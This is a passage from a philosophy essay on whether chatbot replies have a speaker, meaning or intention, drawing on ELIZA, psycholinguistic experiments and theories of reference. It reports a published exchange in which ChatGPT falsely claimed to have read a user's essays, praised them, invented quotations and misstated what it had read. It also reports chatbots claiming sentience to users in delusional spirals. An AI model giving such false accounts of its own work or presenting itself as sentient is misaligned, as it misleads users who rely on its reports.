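Start with a prior of 0.5, and let E be fluent text. Suppose a chatbot would produce it with probability 0.99 whether or not there was a speaker:

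P(S | E) = 0.495 / (0.495 + 0.495) = 0.5

The probability has not changed, and the same is true for any other prior, as long as the evidence is equally likely in both cases.

Now let E be some behaviour that is less likely without a speaker. Perhaps the chatbot apologises for getting a train time wrong and then, without being asked, corrects the itinerary that it had based on that time. If the probability of this is 0.9 with a speaker and 0.3 without one, then:

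P(S | E) = 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.15) = 0.75

The change depends on the ratio between the two probabilities, here three to one. Someone who started at 0.1 would only get to 0.25.

The ratio is very different for the beach poem. Suppose a person on the beach has a one in a hundred chance of leaving a poem, and the waves alone have a one in a trillion chance. Finding a poem then favours a writer by ten billion to one. A walker who assumes that someone wrote it is reasoning well, even if he turns out to be wrong. Fluent text used to be strong evidence of a speaker for the same reason, and it is weaker evidence now because language models can produce it too.

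If the premises of the projection objection are right, it removes one piece of evidence that someone is speaking but leaves the question open. A user who raised her probability that someone is speaking from 0.5 to 0.9 because the replies sounded natural should return to 0.5. To go lower, she would need a positive reason to doubt it, such as an argument that training can't produce communicative intentions.

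A defender of the objection can try to make the same argument about the corrected itinerary. People often correct such errors in the text that models learn from, and raters presumably like it when a chatbot does so, so perhaps the behaviour also has a probability of 0.9 without a speaker. If so, it isn't evidence either. But the defender has to support that figure separately, because we can't infer how often a system without intentions would correct a timetable from how people read fluent text.

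People on the other side have to be careful not to count the same evidence twice. If a chatbot shows two independent behaviours, each with a probability of 0.9 if their view is true and 0.3 if it is false, a prior of 0.5 rises to 0.9. If the second behaviour always accompanies the first, it adds no evidence, and the prior rises only to 0.75.

### Where a belief comes from and whether it is true

A common reply to debunking arguments is that explaining why someone holds a belief doesn't refute it. If a man thinks it is raining because his horoscope predicted rain, it may still be raining. A defender of the projection objection can accept this, because she concludes only that the impression of a speaker doesn't support the belief that there is one. Similarly, the man shouldn't be confident that it is raining until he looks outside.

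Once we set the impression aside, we still need to decide what to believe. Grzankowski and colleagues favour crediting a system with mental states by default when it behaves as if it had them, unless there is a defeater, which is a reason to withhold that credit. The projection objection is meant to be such a defeater. It succeeds against a default based on fluency alone, but not against one based on a wider range of behaviour, unless the defender can show that we should have expected all of that behaviour anyway. She may prefer the opposite default, that we shouldn't suppose there is a speaker until something requires it. Facts about readers can't settle which default to adopt, because that is a disagreement about the prior.

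### The same habit with people

We also supply intentions when we read what people write. If this habit discredits our impression that someone is speaking when a chatbot replies, it may seem to discredit the same impression about people, and the objection would then prove too much. Grzankowski and colleagues quote a version of this reply, on which we could infer that a lifelong pen-pal had a mind without ever having seen him, so it would be arbitrary to deny a mind to a machine that could correspond with us in the same way.

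The defender answers that we have independent grounds in the case of people. They have bodies like ours and act as we do, and Grzankowski and colleagues agree that we have less to go on with a chatbot or a hidden pen-pal. *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* makes a similar point about reports of conscious experience, which count as important evidence in humans because so much behavioural, neural and developmental evidence accompanies them. Something like this holds for speaking too, since we have seen people ask for the salt and then use it, or say they will phone and then phone.

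The pen-pal is a harder case because we have never watched him do anything. But we know, and not just from reading letters, that letters have nearly always come from people. This knowledge is less useful now that a stranger who writes to us online might be using a chatbot or might be one. The objection therefore weakens some of our judgments about people, but this is hardly absurd, because we have less reason to trust those judgments than we once had.

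The defender's answer explains why we can trust the impression with people, but it doesn't show that chatbots aren't speakers. A chatbot has no human body and no childhood, but Grice's conditions for meaning something include neither. Someone who thinks a human body and a childhood are necessary for having intentions needs a separate argument.

### When the interpretation keeps predicting

A more serious reply appeals to successful prediction. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", which means treating a system as if it had beliefs, desires and goals to predict and explain what it does. A user takes this stance when she thinks, "It's trying to find me a cheap flight, so it will ask whether I can travel midweek." If it does ask, her case differs from seeing a dog in a cloud, which doesn't help anyone predict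 where the cloud will go. Her habits of interpretation explain why she saw the system that way, but not why her prediction came true.

The defender can answer that we may be able to predict a system by attributing intentions to it, even if it has none. Readers of detective stories often work out what the detective will do next by thinking about what he wants, although he doesn't exist. Similarly, we can often predict a model's output by treating the model as a person, because it was trained on human writing and produces text that follows human patterns.

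She can also point out that these predictions are fragile. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, a 2025 paper, accepts that the intentional stance is often useful with language models. But it warns that a change of context easily alters a model's apparent beliefs, and that models readily take a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role. A user who relies on what a chatbot "believes" about a flight may find that rewording the question makes the belief disappear.

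The comparison with fiction only partly helps the defender, because the novelist's intentions are behind the detective's behaviour. We would still have to ask what, if anything, plays the novelist's part when a chatbot replies. Fragility comes in degrees, and researchers can measure it by changing the wording or the setting and checking whether the same interpretation still predicts what the system does. An apparent aim that survived many such changes would be hard to attribute to the reader. It might still not be a communicative intention, and *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* treats the case for stronger attributions separately for each capacity.

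### Meaning, intention, mind and accountability

The impression of a speaker can include several different things. A user who reads "I'll remind you tomorrow" may supply any of these:

- **Meaning:** she takes the marks to be words with a definite sense.
- **An intention:** she thinks that someone wanted to tell her something by them.
- **A mind:** she thinks that someone has thoughts or feelings, and perhaps cares whether she gets to the dentist.
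- **Accountability:** she thinks that someone will have to answer for it if no reminder comes.

We sometimes make sense of a text without imagining a mind behind it, although Bender's phrase links the two. Hobbs thinks we can interpret things without imagining an agent behind them. If we type "1129.35 − 959.47" into a pocket calculator and it displays "169.88", we read the answer just as we would if a person had typed it, and we don't suppose that the calculator intends anything. Hobbs understands the appeal of the opposite view, since we are so good at reasoning about human action, and he speculates that the habit of imagining agents helps to explain polytheism and conspiracy theories.

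The same example separates accountability from intention. Hobbs imagines copying the figure onto his tax return and signing it, which would make him legally responsible for it. If he thought the calculator meant to inform him of something, he would be mistaken, but somebody would still have to answer for the number.

A misprint can mean something that nobody intended. A *New York Times* article about the Pioneer 10 spacecraft should have mentioned a message in the form of a "plaque" showing where the spacecraft came from, but the newspaper printed "plague". Readers who laugh at this have understood the printed sentence. If they think the journalist was joking, they are wrong about the intention, but they still understand what the words mean.

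Knapp and Michaels would not accept this, because for them meaning just is what the author intended. *The Empirical Triumph of Theory* contrasts them with Bender, Gebru and colleagues, who say that words need grounding in intent because they treat meaning and intent as separate things. If Knapp and Michaels are right, a user who wrongly supposes that someone intended a reply is also wrong to think that it means anything. On Hobbs's view, she is wrong only about the intention. Mandelkern and Linzen similarly separate whether a model's words refer to things from whether the model itself refers to them.

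*We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* notes that when people attribute a mind to something, they make separate judgments about whether it can act and whether it can feel. If a user is wrong to think that a chatbot feels bad about its mistake, it does not follow that the chatbot had no aim of correcting the mistake.

A defender therefore has to make the objection separately for each of the four. It is most convincing about feelings, since imitating human writing is enough to produce warm and apologetic sentences. It has much less force against accountability, which depends on facts outside the text. If a shop's chatbot quotes a price, the customer may be wrong to think that anyone meant to offer it to her, but the law and what the shop has agreed to determine whether it has to honour that price.

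## Do readers in fact hear a speaker in chatbot text?

The projection objection starts from the claim that fluent text gives readers the impression of a speaker whether or not there is one. Researchers usually test this by showing people the same words under different labels and comparing their interpretations. The earliest evidence is less systematic and comes from people who typed their troubles into a program in the 1960s.

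### ELIZA

ELIZA, the program that imitated a psychotherapist, followed rules that a person could apply by hand. Weizenbaum (1966) compared it to a foreigner who hears "I am very unhappy these days" but understands only "I am". Wanting to seem sympathetic, he puts a stock phrase in front of the words he didn't understand and asks, "How long have you been very unhappy these days?"

ELIZA first scanned the user's sentence for keywords, such as "you". Each keyword had templates for splitting a sentence into parts, and each template had rules for building a reply from those parts. For example, the template (0 YOU 0 ME), where 0 stands for any number of words, split "It seems that you hate me" into "It seems that", "you", "hate" and "me". The rule (WHAT MAKES YOU THINK I 3 YOU) then inserted the third part to produce "What makes you think I hate you". If ELIZA found no keyword, it printed an empty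 remark or reused something from earlier in the conversation.

In Weizenbaum's sample conversation, a user types "Well, my boyfriend made me come here" and ELIZA prints "YOUR BOYFRIEND MADE YOU COME HERE". A few lines later, the user writes about her mother and father.

Weizenbaum chose psychotherapy because a therapist can ask naive questions without seeming ignorant. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the psychiatrist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes the psychiatrist has some reason for asking. Weizenbaum noted that people also credit their partner with background knowledge, insight and reasoning ability. He called these assumptions "the speaker's contribution to the conversation", where the speaker is the human user.

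Gleick recounts in *Your Chatbot Is Not Your Friend* that Weizenbaum's secretary, who knew how his program ELIZA worked, asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private. Weizenbaum later wrote that very short exposures to the program could "induce powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". Computer scientists call this the ELIZA effect.

ELIZA's rules treated boyfriends and unhappiness only as words, so users supplied any understanding they found in its replies. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* draws the same lesson, that people's habits of interpretation can produce such attributions without any matching capacity in the system. But this evidence doesn't show how common or sincere the attributions were. Weizenbaum's paper doesn't count users, and he said that ELIZA worked best when people were instructed to type as they would talk to a psychiatrist,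 so some may have been playing along. The secretary's request is also ambiguous, since people want privacy when they write in a diary too.

### Politeness to a computer

In the 1990s, researchers at Stanford began to study such reactions in controlled experiments. Nass (1992), in *Computers Are Social Actors*, reported that even experienced computer users judged computers by social rules, such as the rule that praise from others is more valid than self-praise.

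The best-known experiment, from 1994, tested whether people are polite to computers. People tend to give kinder answers when an interviewer asks about himself than when somebody else asks about him. A computer program that never called itself "I" taught each participant some facts about American culture, gave a test and praised its own teaching. Some participants then rated the teaching on the same computer, and others on an identical one in another room. The first group gave an average score of 5.6 and the second 4.5, as if the first group were sparing the computer's feelings.

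Nass and Moon (2000) argued in *Machines and Mindlessness* that people apply social rules to computers "mindlessly", meaning out of habit. The Stanford group did not conclude that people believe computers have feelings. Its theory became known as *Computers Are Social Actors*, and supporters usually contrasted it with anthropomorphism, which they defined as a sincere, conscious belief that a thing has human characteristics. *Anthropomorphism of computers* questions this contrast by asking whether anthropomorphism could itself be mindless. The dispute matters here because a user who thanks a chatbot out of habit may not think anyone was speaking to her.

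Sundar and Nass (2000), in *Source orientation in human-computer interaction*, found evidence against the possibility that the participants were being polite to the programmer. They gave everyone in this study an identical session with a computer, but told some that they were dealing with a computer and others that they were dealing with its programmers. The two groups responded differently, which suggests that people who think they are dealing with a computer don't have an unseen programmer in mind.

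The politeness result has not held up. Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated the experiment with 132 participants; the original comparison had about ten people in each group. In the repeat, both groups gave an average score of 5.7. The original theory held that the reaction was automatic and would not fade with experience, because human brains evolved when only living creatures behaved socially. Heyselaar thinks the reaction occurs only while a technology is new, but also mentions that participants may have been polite on both computers because people now assume all computers are connected. The original result may also have been a fluke, which is a real risk with so few people. In any case, the experiment used a desktop tutoring program that avoids the word "I", which is very unlike a chatbot.

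### A game of hints

Politeness is at best indirect evidence about intentions. Taking a hint is closer to what Grice had in mind, because the listener has to ask why the speaker chose these words rather than others. Mayn, Loy and Demberg (2024), in *Capable but not cooperative?*, tested whether people ask this about ChatGPT.

Their 40 participants played a reference game, in which a sender uses one word to pick out one of three objects. Suppose the objects include a red square and a red circle, and the message is "red". Participants know that the sender could choose only "red", "green", "circle" or "triangle". A sender who meant the red circle could have said "circle". No message says "square", so a sender who chose "red" with the listener in mind probably meant the red square. Participants divided 100 points among the objects based on how likely the sender was to mean each one. If they took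 the message literally, they would give the square and the circle about 50 points each.

The researchers told participants that ChatGPT 3.5 had written the messages. They compared the results with those of an earlier experiment in which other participants believed that the sender was an adult or a four-year-old child:

| Supposed sender | Average points for the intended object | Participants who reasoned from the unused message | Participants who guessed between two objects |
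|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 70.8 | 17 of 40 | 16 of 40 |
| ChatGPT | 60.4 | 11 of 40 | 20 of 40 |
| Four-year-old child | 56.8 | 6 of 40 | 23 of 40 |

A literal reader would give the intended object 50 points. On average, participants went above that by about half as much for ChatGPT's messages as for an adult's. Yet when asked how likely it was that ChatGPT could do the reasoning needed to choose the best message, they gave an average answer of 4.05 out of 5. Most of those who answered 5 had interpreted ChatGPT's messages literally.

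Some participants may not have seen the trick until the questionnaire explained it. Mayn and colleagues also suggest that people may think ChatGPT can choose words helpfully but not expect it to. They cite an experiment by Peña and colleagues in which people took a computer partner's viewpoint into account less than a human partner's. The difference disappeared when the experimenters stressed that the computer was a collaborator with a shared goal.

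The participants had little experience with ChatGPT, and the system they had in mind was much weaker than current ones. More basically, the game measures how sophisticated an intention people attribute to the sender, not whether they attribute one. Someone who splits the points between the two red objects still assumes that the sender wrote "red" to pick out something red. The child scored lower than ChatGPT, but that doesn't show that participants thought a four-year-old means nothing by her words.

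A high score does not establish that people believe in a speaker, either. In *Human Agency & Theories of Machine*, Nouwen describes a pilot of a similar game in which participants could also answer that the bot had made an error. They took the hint in 96 per cent of cases, about the same as the 94 per cent he gives for a game about a person's choice of words. This conflicts with the lower score for ChatGPT, though a pilot deserves less weight. Nouwen argues that people can take such hints without attributing mental states to the machine, by working out what an idealised, sensible sender would mean. A participant could reason this way and still think that no one had sent the message.

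### Irony or mistake?

Interpreting irony depends even more on what the reader thinks the speaker had in mind. A friend who says "You ate so healthily!" to someone who has eaten fried chicken all day is probably teasing, unless she misheard what the person ate and is mistaken.

Rao, Wu and Cai (2025), in *Neural Dynamics of AI-attributed Irony Reveal a Partial Intentional Stance*, showed dialogues like this to 59 native speakers of Mandarin. They told 29 participants that the replies came from an AI companion and the other 30 that the replies came from a person, though the researchers had scripted every line themselves. Each participant read 40 replies that contradicted what came before and 40 that fitted it, such as the same remark made to someone who had eaten salad. Afterwards, the participants classified the replies that didn't fit as irony, misunderstanding, politeness or something else.

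Readers in the AI group chose misunderstanding 455 times, or for about 16 of the 40 lines per person, compared with 177 times, or about 6 lines per person, in the human group. Irony was still the most common reading of the supposed AI's replies, chosen 634 times, compared with 842 in the human group. When readers took a line as ironic, the AI or human label made no significant difference to whether they found it sarcastic or humorous.

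The researchers also recorded electrical activity from the scalp, a method called electroencephalography or EEG. They averaged the voltage over many sentences, starting from the moment when the key word, such as "healthily", appeared. Two features of the resulting curve mattered most:

- The P200 is a positive swing about 200 milliseconds after the word. Researchers associate it with first noticing that a word doesn't fit.
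- The P600 is a later positive swing, starting at about 500 milliseconds. In studies of irony, researchers link it to the work of rejecting the literal reading and finding the intended one.

For each feature, Rao and colleagues subtracted the response to the literal version from the response to the ironic one. The difference was smaller in the AI group than in the human group, at 0.21 versus 0.50 microvolts for the P200 and 0.35 versus 0.62 for the P600. They conclude that people only partly treat an AI as having intentions, and put less effort into working out what it meant.

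The P600 result is hard to interpret, however. Within the AI group, people who considered AI more sincere or more trustworthy also had smaller P600 differences, which Rao and colleagues take to mean that they found the irony easier to understand. So a small P600 is taken to show that readers attributed less intention in one comparison, and that they found the intention more easily in the other. Both explanations could be right, but we can't tell from the size of the response which one applies, so the classifications are better evidence.

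The classifications have problems too. Rao and colleagues did not register their analysis in advance, and they point out that some of the scripted lines may have seemed unnatural and that participants may have been reluctant to accuse a person of misunderstanding. Participants who chose "misunderstanding" could also still have thought that someone meant the reply. Someone who misunderstands a remark about fried chicken and praises the meal still means the praise. Participants could not classify the reply as just a string of words, so the 455 answers show that they often didn't take it as a joke, but not that they saw no speaker.

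Earlier experiments by the same group suggest that readers expect language models to be unreliable about facts but good at grammar. When readers believed that a model had written a text, their brains responded less to nonsensical sentences and more to grammatical errors. *A model of rational interlocutors* (2026) predicts that the weaker response to nonsense will fade as people come to think that AI systems know more. If so, results from 2025 may already understate how readers respond to current models.

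### An unreliable speaker

A sentence can convey information without stating it. "Anna's brother lives in Madrid" presupposes, or takes for granted, that Anna has a brother, and listeners who have never heard of Anna usually accept this without comment. Linguists call this acceptance accommodation. It is cooperative because the listener lets the speaker add to what they both treat as known.

*How humans process language (they think) is machine generated*, a 2025 preprint, reports that people do this with sentences labelled as AI-generated. They also tended to believe the sentences, even when they considered the source unreliable. In a second experiment, people responded similarly to an unreliable human, so they may reason about both kinds of text in the same way.

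This suggests another explanation for the irony results. Rao and colleagues compared an AI with an ordinary person, not with somebody who often misunderstands. Readers might have classified such a person's replies as misunderstandings just as often as the AI's. If so, the AI label mattered because of what it implies about competence. *Speaker effects in language comprehension*, a review, similarly proposes treating artificial agents as a new "demographic" of speaker. Listeners already adjust their interpretation to a speaker's age, gender and region, and they may do the same for AI.

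Still, the preprint's result is compatible with readers treating AI text like an unreliable thermometer, without attributing intentions to it. Accommodation is somewhat better evidence that readers hear a speaker, but a reader may also accommodate only because the sentence makes no sense to her otherwise.

### Working systems and real conversations

Reading a scripted line is very different from talking to a chatbot. In a more realistic task, Das, Demberg and Feit (2026), in *Must AI Spell It Out?*, had 114 people monitor four simulated drones while a voice assistant announced problems. For some participants, the assistant shortened its alerts when it calculated that the listener could work out the rest. If a participant's briefing had mentioned that drone 3's battery would fail, for example, the assistant might say only "battery low", without naming the drone.

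Participants correctly resolved 95.3 per cent of the shortened alerts and 97.9 per cent of the full ones. From the words alone, they would have been right only 29 per cent of the time. So people readily fill in what a machine leaves out, even under time pressure. But the experiment had no group that believed a person was speaking. The briefing alone might also explain these results, since someone who expects drone 3's battery to fail would respond the same way to an unlabelled warning light. And the assistant was a planning program that chose between alerts, not a chatbot.

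Petrasch and Jucks (2026), in *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs*, studied what people expect a chatbot to understand. They showed 327 students recordings of conversations with ChatGPT's voice function. In one, a chatbot tells Hannah that the cafeteria is still open, she finds it shut, and she says in a neutral tone, "Thanks for sending me to the cafeteria." The chatbot could not know that the doors were locked, but in stories of this kind, 35.8 per cent of answers said that it had taken the remark as sarcastic, compared with 1.4 per cent when everything had gone well. Fewer answers, 17.7 per cent, predicted that it would apologise or respond in a similar way.

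People make the same mistake with each other when they assume a listener knows what they know. Petrasch and Jucks had no human comparison group, so they can't say whether the students made it more or less often with a chatbot. The students were also judging the chatbot as a listener in someone else's conversation. Expecting it to notice sarcasm is not quite the same as thinking it means what it says, although both involve treating it as a conversation partner.

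Labels also affect live conversation. Dolan (2025), in *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human*, reports an experiment in which people told a chatbot more about themselves, and found the exchange more supportive, if they believed it was human. How developers and the media describe the technology may also matter. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) compared videos that presented language models as machines, tools or companions, and found that the companion version changed which mental capacities viewers thought the models had.

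Readers depend on such labels partly because the text alone is a limited guide to who wrote it. In *A moral Turing test* (2026), participants read justifications for moral and other choices and guessed whether a person or a language model had written each one. They did better than chance but were right less than 75 per cent of the time.

Individuals also differ a good deal. *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (2026) describes people who chatted with a chatbot called Day and then learned something about how it worked. One decided that Day had been "the mastermind of our conversation", while another said that the explanation didn't matter at all. Learning how Day worked made the first person attribute more of a plan to it. Weizenbaum had hoped for the opposite when he published ELIZA's rules, expecting the magic to crumble once people saw how the program worked.

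The most extreme cases come from chat logs. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined conversations in which users had developed delusional beliefs, and found that all of them had treated the chatbot as sentient. Because the study focused on such cases, it doesn't show how common the belief is among users in general. The chatbots also contributed to the belief. In all but one participant's logs, the chatbot claimed to have emotions or otherwise presented itself as sentient, and it was 3.9 times as likely to do so in the three messages after a user expressed romantic interest. These users were therefore responding to text that claimed sentience, rather than reading a mind into neutral text.

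### Why the readers' reactions can't settle who is right

Bender's statement that skilled language users can't help imagining a mind behind a text is too strong for these results, if it means a mind with a full set of human intentions. People do seem to understand the words automatically, but how much intention they add depends on who or what they think produced the words, how competent they think it is, and whether they expect it to cooperate. So projection, in the loose sense of supplying an intention without checking for one, is real but partial. Readers may project less than the experiments suggest, because none of the experiments gave participants a clear way to answer that nobody was speaking.

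The irony experiment doesn't show whether readers are right to supply an intention. The researchers had scripted all the replies, so both groups were wrong about the source. The human group credited teasing remarks to a person who had never taken part in the conversation, but their mistake isn't evidence that people are incapable of irony. Likewise, the AI group's greater scepticism isn't evidence about whether an AI system could be ironic, because no AI system had written any of the replies.

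Using real chatbot output would not remove the problem, because readers could believe and respond the same way whether or not the chatbot had an intention. Petrasch and Jucks come closest to checking what people attribute to a chatbot against the facts about it, since they knew that the chatbot had no information about the locked doors. But a human adviser on the phone would not have had that information either, so the students were mistaken about what the listener could know, not about whether it had a mind.

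We can be confident that ELIZA's users were wrong to credit it with insight into their families, because Weizenbaum published its rules and none of them contains any such insight. The secretary would have wanted to be alone with the program just as much if it had understood every word.

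## Can a sentence have meaning when no one means anything by it?

The claim that a chatbot's words mean nothing depends on premise 5, which ties their meaning to the intentions of whoever produced them. One reply is that "Madrid is the capital of Spain" is a sentence of a public language, so it has its ordinary meaning whatever the machine intends.

Stone and Stojnić, who call meaning a "low bar", give the fullest defence of this reply. They ask only whether the sentence "Madrid is the capital of Spain" means that Madrid is the capital of Spain when Claude produces it, not whether Claude itself means it.

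### A false reply

Their main example is Amanda Guinzburg's exchange with ChatGPT, which she published as screenshots in June 2025. She wanted help choosing essays to send to a literary agent. When she asked how ChatGPT would know which were strongest, it replied, "I'll know by reading them, the same way an editor or agent would". She sent a link to the first essay, and ChatGPT called it "a stunning piece".

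She began to doubt that ChatGPT was reading the essays when its response to one left out Madonna and Instagram. It then invented quotations, including one that called Instagram "a collective adolescent breakdown". Later, ChatGPT said that it could usually read posts on the website Medium but had failed to open one on Substack. This was also false, because it hadn't read the Medium posts either.

The obvious complaint about these replies is that they were false. A sentence can be false only if it represents things as being a certain way, so anyone who makes this complaint seems to grant that the replies meant something. Stone and Stojnić find the same assumption in other common criticisms. People compare what a chatbot's sentences mean with the facts when they accuse it of "hallucination", or inventing plausible details, and with what the user wants to hear when they accuse it of sycophancy.

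A critic who thinks the replies are meaningless can restate the complaint by saying that ChatGPT produced text that readers tend to take as a claim to have read the essays. Hattiangadi and Schoubye call what such readers supply "ersatz meaning". On their account, we pretend that a competent English speaker wrote the words, and often learn something true by doing so. "False" would then mean false according to the pretence, so our habit of calling chatbot replies false doesn't prove that they have meaning of their own. Stone and Stojnić worry that if we explain meaning away like this whenever a suitable intention is missing, we will have to do the same with a good deal of human speech.

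### When people say what they didn't mean

Suppose a doctor wants to remind their child about a school test, but accidentally sends the message "Don't forget the test at 4pm" to a nurse, who then gives a patient a medical test at four. The doctor never meant to tell the nurse anything, yet the nurse can fairly claim to have followed the doctor's instructions. Stone and Stojnić think it would be bizarre to say that the message only seemed to mean something. The nurse understood the message correctly despite being wrong about what the doctor meant.

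Slips of the tongue show even more clearly that what a sentence means can differ from what its speaker intends. A quiz contestant wants to say that cats belong to the family Felidae, but says "Rats belong to the family Felidae." She loses the point, even if everyone can tell that it was a slip. Her sentence was false because "rats" still meant rats, even though she never intended to use the word.

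Psychologists who study speech have a standard explanation of such errors. A speaker starts with a message that is not yet in words. Each concept in the message activates an entry in her mental lexicon, or store of words, and the activation spreads to related entries. The concept of a dog activates "dog", but also "cat" and "bone". The most active entry then controls the later stages, which work out the grammar, the sounds and the movements of the mouth. If a related entry is the most active, she says "tennis bat" instead of "tennis racket". If the error happens later, among the sounds, "big feet" comes out as "fig beet".

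These stages are automatic and mostly unconscious, so Stone and Stojnić doubt that a single intention controls them all. They conclude that the word a person has produced depends on which entry her mind selected, and that the entry's identity depends on its history. Two people use the same word if their entries trace back, through other speakers, to the same coining. "Racket" for a noise and "racket" for sports equipment are different words with the same spelling, because the first began as an imitation of the sound and the second goes back to an Arabic word for the palm of the hand.

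This theory agrees with Hattiangadi and Schoubye about Sita, who mistook sports equipment for a flying mammal and called it a bat. Her mind selected the word for the mammal, so what she said was false. The quiz contestant's case is harder for them. They hold that having an implicit intention consists in having a thought that explains what one says, and the thought that explains why the contestant said "rats" was about cats.

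They could answer that the contestant still intended to speak English, and that this general intention gave "rats" its English meaning when the more specific one failed. The slip shows that a word can have its meaning without an intention to use that very word, but since every human speaker in these examples has some intentions, it doesn't show that a word can have meaning when its producer has none. To extend the argument from human slips to chatbots, Stone and Stojnić need their theory of word selection, and it has to fit a language model.

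### Selecting words without a mind

Stone and Stojnić think a language model's patterns of activation serve as its dictionary. They cite evidence that trained models generally distinguish fine-grained senses of a word and associate each sense with particular grammatical constructions. The model learned these patterns from text in which people had used the words, so its "racket" has a history that goes back to their use of the word. A wave that happened to leave the letters of "Spain" in the sand would have selected nothing, and its marks would have no such history.

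On this account, using a word requires a process that selects items with the right history and combines them as the language's conventions allow, and a language model has such a process. The model doesn't have to take part in the conventions, which on the usual view would require intending to coordinate with other people. Similarly, a chess program doesn't intend to follow the rules of chess, but its programmers built it to act in accordance with them, and we are entitled to treat its output as chess moves.

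The history of a word's use doesn't always settle what the word refers to. In "I'll know by reading them", the reference of "them" also depends on the conversation. Many philosophers think the speaker's intention settles it, but Stone and Stojnić argue that rules of the language do. In "Phil tickled Stanley, and Liz poked him", for example, "him" refers to Phil if the second half describes a result of the first, and to Stanley if the two halves draw a parallel.

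They argue that the link between the clauses is more than a clue to what the speaker had in mind, citing an example from the linguist Andrew Kehler: "Margaret Thatcher admires Ronald Reagan, and George W. Bush absolutely worships her." People find this sentence odd because they hear "her" as a mistaken reference to Reagan, although Thatcher is the only woman mentioned and the speaker obviously has her in mind. If listeners simply looked for the most likely intention, the sentence would sound fine to them.

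The example is good evidence that a rule can override an intention, but it doesn't show that rules are always enough. "Phil tickled Stanley, and Liz poked him" has two readings, which Stone and Stojnić treat as two sentences with different underlying structures. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could ask what makes a chatbot's output one of these rather than the other. Stone and Stojnić would look to how the system produced the words and how the parts of the conversation are connected, which may not always give a single answer. The Madrid sentence largely avoids the problem because it has no pronoun to interpret.

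### Luke, Peano and the beech tree

Mandelkern and Linzen defend a narrower claim, that a language model's words can refer to things. They rely on externalism, the view that what a word refers to depends partly on facts outside its user's head. Their example is Luke, the friend who texts that Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete. Suppose Luke has read only one sentence about Peano, and it made that false claim. He couldn't tell Peano from Gödel, and his only real belief about Peano is true of Gödel instead. Even so, his message is about Peano, which is why it is false.

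Putnam gave a similar example with trees. Many people can't tell an elm from a beech. If one of them points at an elm and says "This is a beech", she has said something false, so her word "beech" must refer to beeches. It does so because English speakers have long used the word that way and because she defers to people who know about trees, not because of her own knowledge.

These cases weaken the common argument that a language model can't use "apple" to refer to apples because it has never seen or tasted one. Luke can refer to Peano without ever having had contact with him. The cases also counter the argument that a model receives only form. The strings in its training data have histories of use that connect them to things in the world, and Mandelkern and Linzen think those histories can fix what the words refer to even if the model has no access to them. Bender and Koller, however, were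 mainly asking whether a model could learn the connection between words and things, and it might be unable to do so even if the connection exists.

Mandelkern and Linzen say that to refer to something with a word, a user must belong to a speech community whose use of the word leads back to that thing. They don't claim to know whether language models belong to such a community. One point in favour of the models is that they converse in ordinary ways, unlike ants leaving tracks in the sand.

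They imagine Izzy to show that joining a speech community might take very little contact with the world. He has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber with only a text screen that responds to his brainwaves, and he gradually learns to write messages, including "Get me out of here!" Most people would say that he has joined our speech community and that his word "Peano" refers to Peano. His case is a persuasive argument against requiring eyes and hands for membership. But he presumably wants to get out, so his case can't show that something without wants or intentions could join.

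Other philosophers disagree about whether we need a theory of this kind. Koch (2025), in *Babbling stochastic parrots?*, also argues that the names and kind terms models produce have their usual reference. According to *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026), Koch thinks they inherit it from the training data through a "reference-sustaining mechanism". Green objects that this strategy is needlessly controversial and offers an alternative that draws on Austin. Koch has since defended the strategy against that alternative.

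### Living off other people's words

Philosophers writing about language models often ask whether the models' internal states are about the world in the way that thoughts are. Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, considers this the wrong place to start, because a person who uses a word relies on a language that already exists, while a thought need not rely on anything similar. Grindrod turns instead to theories of language, and picks two on which a model's words might be meaningful even if the model has no communicative intentions.

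One is Gareth Evans's account of names. Each name has a naming practice, a body of publicly shared information about whoever or whatever bears it. "Producers" deal with the bearer directly and can add to the information, while "consumers" only draw on it. Everyone alive today is a consumer of the name "Aristotle".

On Grindrod's version, a user must have taken in the information that goes with a name to be a consumer of it. A language model seems to have done so, since it can answer questions about Aristotle and rephrase or expand on its answers. Even models that have only been pre-trained are fairly good at recognising that "Barbara" in a sentence names a person and "UK" a place. Language models are consumers of every name they use, because they never deal directly with the people or things named. Grindrod likes this result because one can then agree with the sceptics that language models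 are parasitic on human speakers, but still deny that this makes the models' words meaningless.

Evans also required a speaker to show an intention to take part in a particular naming practice, a condition Grindrod leaves out. Evans needed it mainly for names that several people share, and Grindrod suggests that later text may settle which person a name refers to. For example, if a reply about "Paris" goes on to mention Helen and the Trojan War, the name refers to the prince, not the city.

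The other theory is Ruth Millikan's. She thinks words and grammatical forms survive because both speakers and hearers benefit from them. People keep using declarative sentences, for example, partly because these often give hearers true beliefs. A sentence can have this function even when it fails to perform it, just as an umbrella that has blown inside out is still for keeping off the rain. A word's lineage is what matters, "not its mental luggage", as Grindrod puts it.

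On this theory, a word is meaningful only if its function is part of the reason it has appeared again. A word that an ant traces in the sand has no meaning, because the ant traced it by coincidence. Grindrod says the same of words from a very simple program that chooses each word by looking only at the one before, because its analysis is too shallow. He thinks a large language model's words do have meaning, since in learning when people use a word, the model also picks up on why they use it.

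However, the line between the two programs is hard to draw. Some word pairs are common in the simple program's data because people found them useful, so the function of words has some influence on its output too. The large model is more sensitive to that function, but this looks like a difference of degree. Grindrod himself accepts that the function explains a model's words differently from a person's.

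### Does borrowing a word take an intention?

The philosopher Saul Kripke, whose account of names inspired much of this work, thought that a name passes from speaker to speaker along a chain. But he added that someone who learns a name must intend to use it with the same reference as the person he learned it from. Someone who hears "Napoleon" and decides it would be a nice name for his pet aardvark doesn't meet this condition.

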